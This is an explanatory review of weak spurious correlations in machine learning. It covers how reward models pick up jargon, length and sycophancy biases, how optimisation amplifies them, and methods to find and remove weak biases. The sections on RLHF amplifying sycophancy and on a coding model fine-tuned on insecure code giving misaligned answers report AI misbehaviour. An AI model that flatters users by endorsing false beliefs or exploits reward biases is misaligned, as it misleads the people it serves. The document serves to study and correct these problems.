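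The size of these preferences is harder to explain. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher reward, so one that gave jargon a fixed bonus of 0.18 would choose the jargon in every pair that was otherwise equal. The models chose it in fewer than half the pairs, so they can't have learned a simple fixed bonus. In the training data, jargon may have appeared alongside other things that people wanted, such as a detailed answer to a technical question. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% for structure isn't evidence of amplification, because even a perfectly calibrated fixed bonus would produce 100%.

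The results for length are clearer evidence against the training skew as the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length correlated with people's choices in largely the same way in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. The training sample therefore probably didn't favour long answers, yet the reward models did. Their preference may come from the language models they were built on, or from other features that correlate with length.

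A direct test would be to train reward models on several versions of the data with different jargon skews, much as Bissoto and colleagues did with coloured squares. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried a remedy. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

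| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The new pairs always penalise the feature, so they can't help much with structure, which people like. The improvement for jargon doesn't show what originally caused the preference for it, because an explicit penalty should reduce a preference whatever its cause.

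### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Even a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly can lead to a language model with much stronger ones. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the starting model's. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution. The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

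(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

If jargon adds 0.18 to the reward, training multiplies the odds of jargon by e^(0.18/β). With a β of 0.05, that is a factor of about 34. A model that used jargon in 10% of its answers would then use it in 79%.

| People's preference for the feature | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.05 | New share of answers at β = 0.05, starting from 10% |
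|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5 | 36% |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 34 | 79% |
| 57.1% | 0.29 | 1.3 | 17 | 304 | 97% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 1.9 | 608 | 370,000 | over 99.9% |

At a β of 1, a model that started with jargon in half its answers would end with jargon in 54.4%, the rate at which people chose it. A smaller β strengthens the preference, so the 45.6% of choices that went against jargon lose nearly all their influence.

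This is a major difference from an ordinary classifier, where a 55% cue can reverse only answers that were already close to 50/50. Here, optimisation divides the cue's log-odds of 0.2 by β, so at 0.05 they become 4. (When classifiers exaggerate a correlation in their training data, the causes are different.)

The calculation rests on strong assumptions:

- Jargon adds 0.18 to the reward of every answer, whatever the prompt.
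- Apart from that bonus, answers with and without jargon have the same distribution of rewards under the starting model.
- Developers leave the rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.
- Training reaches the best possible model.

The rewritten pairs already cast doubt on a fixed bonus for jargon. Real training can also stop far short of the best possible model. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for 600 steps with a β of only 0.02. Its average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the same reward model tended to score longer answers somewhat higher on another set of prompts. The factor of 34 is therefore best read as a limit that long training could approach if the other assumptions held.

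### Length bias in human choices

Length is the best-documented of these biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite results from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model applied simple rules to pairs of answers that people had already judged. The rule to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices in 57.1% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and in 57.7% of pairs from PRISM, a set of conversations on controversial topics and values.

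These figures depend on a language model's judgement of excess length, so they don't measure how often people chose the answer with more words. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a match between a rule and people's choices doesn't show that anyone used the rule. Longer answers often contain more useful information, which is a good reason to prefer them.

The length rule applied to about 97% of the pairs in both collections, so the weak correlation runs through nearly all the data. In AlpacaEval, a smaller collection, a rule to choose numbered lists applied to only 12.2% of pairs but matched people's choices in 73.4% of them, while the length rule matched 52.2% of choices.

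Such biases are hard to eliminate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

### When a length penalty causes other problems

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can push a language model towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate this, they repeated their training run, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs per setting.

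| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger penalty shortened the answers without reducing multiple-choice accuracy, but the model became slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. To explain this, Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models score confident answers higher. A length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident.

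The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and too strong a length penalty might alone cause such a fall. The experiment also covers only one language model and one reward model.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that a low average bias can mislead. They tested a published correction that uses a whole dataset to estimate the part of the reward that depends on length, then subtracts it. Over five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five models switched from favouring longer answers to shorter ones.

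Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction worked, because the outcome depends on the language model that developers then optimise. A guarantee requires measuring other biases and the quality of the answers after optimisation. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting biases in preference training reported all of this evidence.

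### When training increases sycophancy

Agreeing with a user who is wrong is a more serious problem than using jargon. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation makes such agreement more common. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the two-step training.) They considered prompts that express a false belief, and compared answers that endorsed the belief with answers that corrected it.

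Very mild optimisation makes agreement more common when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the case exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that optimisation will make agreement more common. Suppose that 95% of the agreeing answers to a prompt beat a correction 55% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 52% of comparisons. But their dislike of the bad answers is strong enough to make the average log-odds negative (0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 4.60 = −0.04), so very mild optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer.

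Stronger optimisation reverses this, because the language model can learn to avoid the few bad answers and keep the others. According to the formula for the best model, agreement in this example becomes rarer only if β is above about 12.5. At a β of 0.05, the odds of agreement increase by a factor of about 53. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that under strong optimisation, rare answers with very high rewards can determine the outcome.

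One test of how often real reward models favour agreement added false user beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers.

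The experiments didn't measure human preferences, so they don't test whether skewed human choices caused the rewards for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. But in the rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time, and the reward models gave it the higher score less often than that. Those rewrites mostly validated a user's opinion rather than a factual error, so both findings may be right.

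Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief.

### Rewards with visible weights

In an ordinary reward model, a small bonus for agreement is hidden among billions of weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built rewards in which such a bonus is visible. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scored answers on 89 of these items and also ranked the answers according to the constitution. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings, which gives each item a single weight.

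When Gemma 3 12B did the scoring and ranking, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy in the reward and trained each model on the answers with the highest rewards. After this training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The preferences in this experiment came from language models, so the positive weight isn't evidence about human raters.

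They also tested a bias that the rubric can't express. They changed some preferences about job recommendations to fit gender stereotypes, then trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models on the altered dataset. The ordinary reward models passed much of the bias on to the language models, while the rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the weighted sum had no direct way to reward the stereotype.

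A rubric can't reveal a skew towards a feature it leaves out, and that feature may still affect the reward through items that correlate with it. Gaebler and colleagues also selected answers from fixed sets of candidates instead of continuously optimising the language model against the reward, so their results don't show whether stronger optimisation would exploit small errors in the rubric's weights.

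## Finding and removing weak biases

A weak bias is easy to remove once someone has identified the feature and labelled it in the data. Getting that far is hard because a weak correlation takes many labelled examples to detect, and a rare one may never appear in a sample. Methods that try to remove unidentified biases generally assume that the bias is strong, and some seriously harm the model when the bias is weak.

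### How many labelled examples a search needs

Someone who suspects that a feature is correlated with the class can label that feature in a random sample and count how often the two agree. If the true agreement rate is 55%, about 780 examples give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

Most searches test many suspected biases. Testing 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 prevents nearly all of them, but it raises the required sample size to about 2,400. The table assumes balanced classes and a feature with two equally common values.

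| Agreement rate | Examples needed, one named feature | Examples needed, 1,000 candidate features |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 24 |
| 80% | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | 190 | 600 |
| 55% | 780 | 2,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 15,000 |

Bissoto and colleagues trained each network in their coloured-square experiments on 2,400 images. Someone searching those images for a 55% cue among 1,000 candidate features would have to label every image for every feature, 2.4 million labels in all, to have a good chance of finding it. The whole training set would be far too small to give them a good chance of finding a 52% cue.

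Rare cues are hard to find by inspecting a random sample. Yang and colleagues found that ten photographs in an unusual setting, out of a collection of 55,838, could be enough to change a network's errors. A random sample of 1,000 photographs from that collection would have an 83% chance of missing all ten. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample would need about 14,500 photographs, and someone would still have to notice that the setting mattered.

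The correlation would then be easy to prove. If the sixty kinds of object in that collection were equally common and unrelated to the setting, the chance that all ten photographs showed the same kind would be about one in ten quadrillion. So proving a correlation is difficult for weak cues but hardly for rare ones, and in both cases someone has to think of the feature before testing it.

### Can explanations reveal an unnamed feature?

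One can look at which features a trained network uses instead of guessing them. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when nobody knows what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of other images to that class when they added the signal, and compared them with networks that switched fewer than 10%.

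Researchers tried three types of explanation: heat maps of the pixels that influenced the model's answer, scores for how much a concept chosen by the user affected it, and lists of the training images that influenced it most.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, even for networks that ignored it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a map of the tag alone, the maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 for networks that didn't. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

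Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, with warning |
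|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed network, but only the group given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores work by testing a concept that someone has already named. The shortcuts were also very strong, and a cue that shifts the output slightly would show up much less clearly in any of these explanations.

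### Attempts since 2022

Newer methods use language models to name possible biases. Ravuru and Srivastava, who found that text classifiers used some surface patterns and ignored others, had a language model read unlabelled examples and write each suspected pattern as a line of code. The code can then label the whole dataset for that pattern with very little computation. The researchers kept a pattern only if its correlation with a label was significant in two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample, after correcting for the number of patterns tested.

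The same lines of code can define groups for repairing a model. On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, retraining the final layer with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with human-labelled groups. This solves much of the labelling problem, at least for text. But the method can only find patterns that the language model proposes, and its minimum odds ratio excludes the weakest ones.

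*S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that names visual features. In a set of 29,967 skin images in which coloured stickers are associated with benign lesions, it produced names such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the stickers. The researchers then used sticker labels to choose which of the named features to filter out, removed the images with those features, and retrained the final classifier. This reduced the rate of errors caused by adding a sticker to a malignant lesion from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is still very high.

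Other recent tests also concern strong biases. *UNBOX* (2026) finds descriptions of spurious features using only a classifier's output probabilities, and its repaired classifier reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) included only models whose accuracy differed by at least 10 points between groups, which rules out most weak biases.

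Another approach is to cluster the heat maps of a whole dataset, so that images the network classifies in different ways end up in different clusters. This works well on an artificial example in which half the zeros are red and all other digits are white. However, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it worked poorly on complex features and very small minority groups. It may also miss a weak cue present in every image, because if the network relies on the cue a little in all of them, no separate cluster forms.

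### Correcting a feature that has a name

If the feature is labeled, one can discard majority examples until it no longer predicts the class. This leaves 10% of the data at 95% agreement and 90% at 55% agreement, so correcting a single weak bias requires discarding much less data than correcting a strong one. Delzer and Bender found that with strong correlations, the validation data contained too few minority examples to choose training settings reliably. A weak bias avoids this problem because, at 55% agreement, 45% of the examples are in the minority.

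This advantage disappears when there are many weak biases. Ten two-valued features and two classes define 2,048 groups, so a training set of 2,400 images would average about one image per group. Balancing each feature separately is easier, but it doesn't remove combinations of features that predict the class. A network may also learn a different clue when one is removed, as the study of beer drinking and knee X-rays found.

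### Using a biased helper model

Many methods avoid labelling the feature by training a second network, a helper, to make the mistakes that a shortcut would cause. They assume that networks learn spurious features more easily than core ones. Kuang and colleagues describe a common version, in which each training example gets this weight:

weight = helper's loss / (helper's loss + main network's loss)

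Suppose the helper has learned to classify birds by their background, which matches the label in 95% of images. It gives the correct label a probability of 95% when the background matches and 5% when it doesn't, so its loss is 0.05 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. The main network has learned nothing yet and has a loss of 0.69 on every image. The weights are then 0.07 for images with a matching background and 0.81 for images with a misleading one. Images with a matching background outnumber the others 19 to 1, but weighting reduces their advantage to about 1.6 to 1 without anyone having to label the backgrounds.

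Now suppose that only 1% of the photographs carry a spurious mark and the rest have no biased feature. The method then goes wrong as follows:

1. The helper can use the mark in only 1% of the photographs. To reduce its loss on the other 99%, it has to learn to recognise the birds.
2. Once it recognises an ordinary bird with 95% confidence, its loss on that photograph is 0.05, so the weight falls to 0.07.
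3. Photographs that the helper gets wrong have weights of up to 0.81 or more. These are now mostly unusual birds, poor pictures and wrong labels.
4. The main network learns relatively little from the ordinary photographs, which are the best source of information about birds.

For example, if 2% of the photographs had wrong labels, those photographs could receive about 19% of the total weight. The same thing happens when every photograph has a background that matches its label only 55% of the time, because recognising birds reduces the helper's loss far more than using the background does.

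### Tests with three kinds of bias

Kuang and colleagues tested such methods on digits with coloured backgrounds. In one training set, each of ten colours went with its own digit 98% of the time. In another, only one colour did. In a third, every colour went with its digit 50% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also used a set without any bias.

The table shows accuracy on test images in which colour gives no information about the digit. Learning from Failure is the basic helper method, and DisEnt also recombines the learned features of different images. Debias in Destruction is the remedy that Kuang and colleagues propose.

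| Training method | Every colour, 98% | One colour, 98% | Every colour, 50% | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 53% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Learning from Failure | 65% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| The same, with Debias in Destruction | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| DisEnt | 67% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, with Debias in Destruction | 71% | 89% | 91% | 92% |

The two helper methods gained 11 to 14 points where the bias was strong and affected every image, but lost 17 to 26 points in the other digit tests. They failed to help even on the images they were meant for. With one biased colour, accuracy on digits with a misleading background fell from 85% with plain training to 58% with Learning from Failure. On small photographs with visual distortions as the cue, the methods lost 8 to 16 points.

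Even the weakest bias in these tests was much stronger than the one in COMPAS. But the methods also failed on unbiased data, so they would probably fail on any bias weaker than those tested.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to the low weight of examples without a biased feature, and their measurements of the weights during training support this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because by their own count every image in the 50% set has a biased colour, and the losses there were almost as large. A simpler explanation for both cases is that the helper learns the core feature whenever doing so reduces its loss more than learning the shortcut does.

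### Destroying the core feature

Debias in Destruction cuts each of the helper's images into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of the digit but leaves the background colour. The helper can no longer learn the digit, so its loss on images without a useful colour stays high and those images keep their weight in the main network's training. For text, Kuang and colleagues shuffled the words. For hair colour in CelebA, they made the helper's images grey.

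This requires knowing the core feature, which is usually much easier than guessing the spurious one. It fails if the shortcut depends on the same information as the core feature. For example, a cue in an object's shape or the order of words could disappear along with the core feature, so the helper could not detect it.

When the bias was low, the remedy mostly restored accuracy to about the level of plain training. The main exception was the set with one biased colour. There, Learning from Failure with the remedy correctly classified 91% of digits with misleading backgrounds, compared with 85% for plain training, but accuracy on the biased digit in its usual colour fell from 99% to 83%. Another helper method with the same remedy got only 32% of those images right, apparently because it had learned to treat the colour as evidence against the digit.

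Kuang and colleagues also tested the remedy on three real datasets, using Just Train Twice, a method that gives more weight to the examples a first network misclassifies. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last column gives results for the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs group labels.

| Dataset | Plain training | Just Train Twice | With Debias in Destruction | With group labels |
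|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Online comments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |

The remedy improved Just Train Twice on all three datasets, but on MNLI the method still did slightly worse than plain training. Kuang and colleagues call the performance "far from satisfactory".

Even a perfect helper would do little to correct for a weak cue. If a cue is right 55% of the time, a helper that can use only that cue has a loss of 0.60 when the cue is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. At the start of training, examples with a misleading cue would get 16% more weight than the others, while balancing the groups requires 22% more. By the time the main network's loss has fallen to 0.1, they would get only 4% more, so the method would do little harm or good.

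A method's success on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on other data. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of images of objects in different settings. They recommend choosing a method that works on a benchmark where the spurious correlation makes the task about as difficult as it is in one's own data. Measuring that difficulty requires group labels, so this advice doesn't help with a bias that nobody has identified.

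### Two methods from 2026

Fazla and Hashemi's method selects examples using two networks, the first of which is a helper. After each pass through the data, the helper's training gives more weight to the examples it already fits best, which reinforces whatever it learned first. The method keeps examples on which the helper had a high loss and fills the remaining places with other examples, chosen by how hard they are for the second network.

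Ordinary training on the selected 10% of the data gave higher worst-group accuracy than class-balanced training on all of it. It rose from 57% to 83% on coloured digits with 99.5% agreement, and from 66% to 84% on a dataset of cars with misleading surroundings. The method used no group labels, even to choose the training settings.

These are strong biases. With a weak cue, the helper is likely to learn the core feature first, and the method would then keep the examples with the hardest core features. In Mulchandani and Kim's pruning experiments, those were the examples that sustained a rare shortcut, so the selection could make the bias worse.

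*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses language models that pick up an unwanted trait from a narrow dataset. For example, a model trained further on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper's method, GRASP, trains the model once as usual and finds the main direction in which each weight matrix changed. It then retrains the original model, removing that direction from every update.

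This works if the main direction belongs to the unwanted trait. The paper proves that it does under three assumptions: the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its changes over many directions, and the trait's push is much larger than the task's. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the match between the direction found and the true one is at least

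1 − 2*m* / (*s*√*r*)

where *s* is the average size of the trait's push, *m* is that of the task's, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. A value of 1 is a perfect match. If *s* is four times *m* and *r* is 25, the match is at least 0.9. But if 55% of the examples push one way and 45% the other, nine-tenths of the push cancels out. The lower limit then falls to zero, which guarantees nothing.

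The guarantee is also of no use when the correlation is natural, meaning the original model already predicts that the trait will accompany the task. Such examples cause only small changes to the model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate because they define a spurious correlation as a surprising one. By that definition, though, a dataset that repeats a gender stereotype already in the model contains no spurious correlation to remove.

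GRASP worked very well on a surprising trait. A large coding model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions, excluding incoherent ones, and GRASP reduced this to zero. With GRASP, the model still wrote vulnerable code, its intended task in this experiment, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training.

A test with financial advice from Reddit came closer to an everyday bias. The training set had 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones. Ordinary training raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 34% to 47%. With GRASP it rose only to 40%, so almost half of the shift remained. The training set had no left-leaning documents to counter the right-leaning ones, so this 70/30 mix is not a weak correlation in the sense of a 70% agreement rate.
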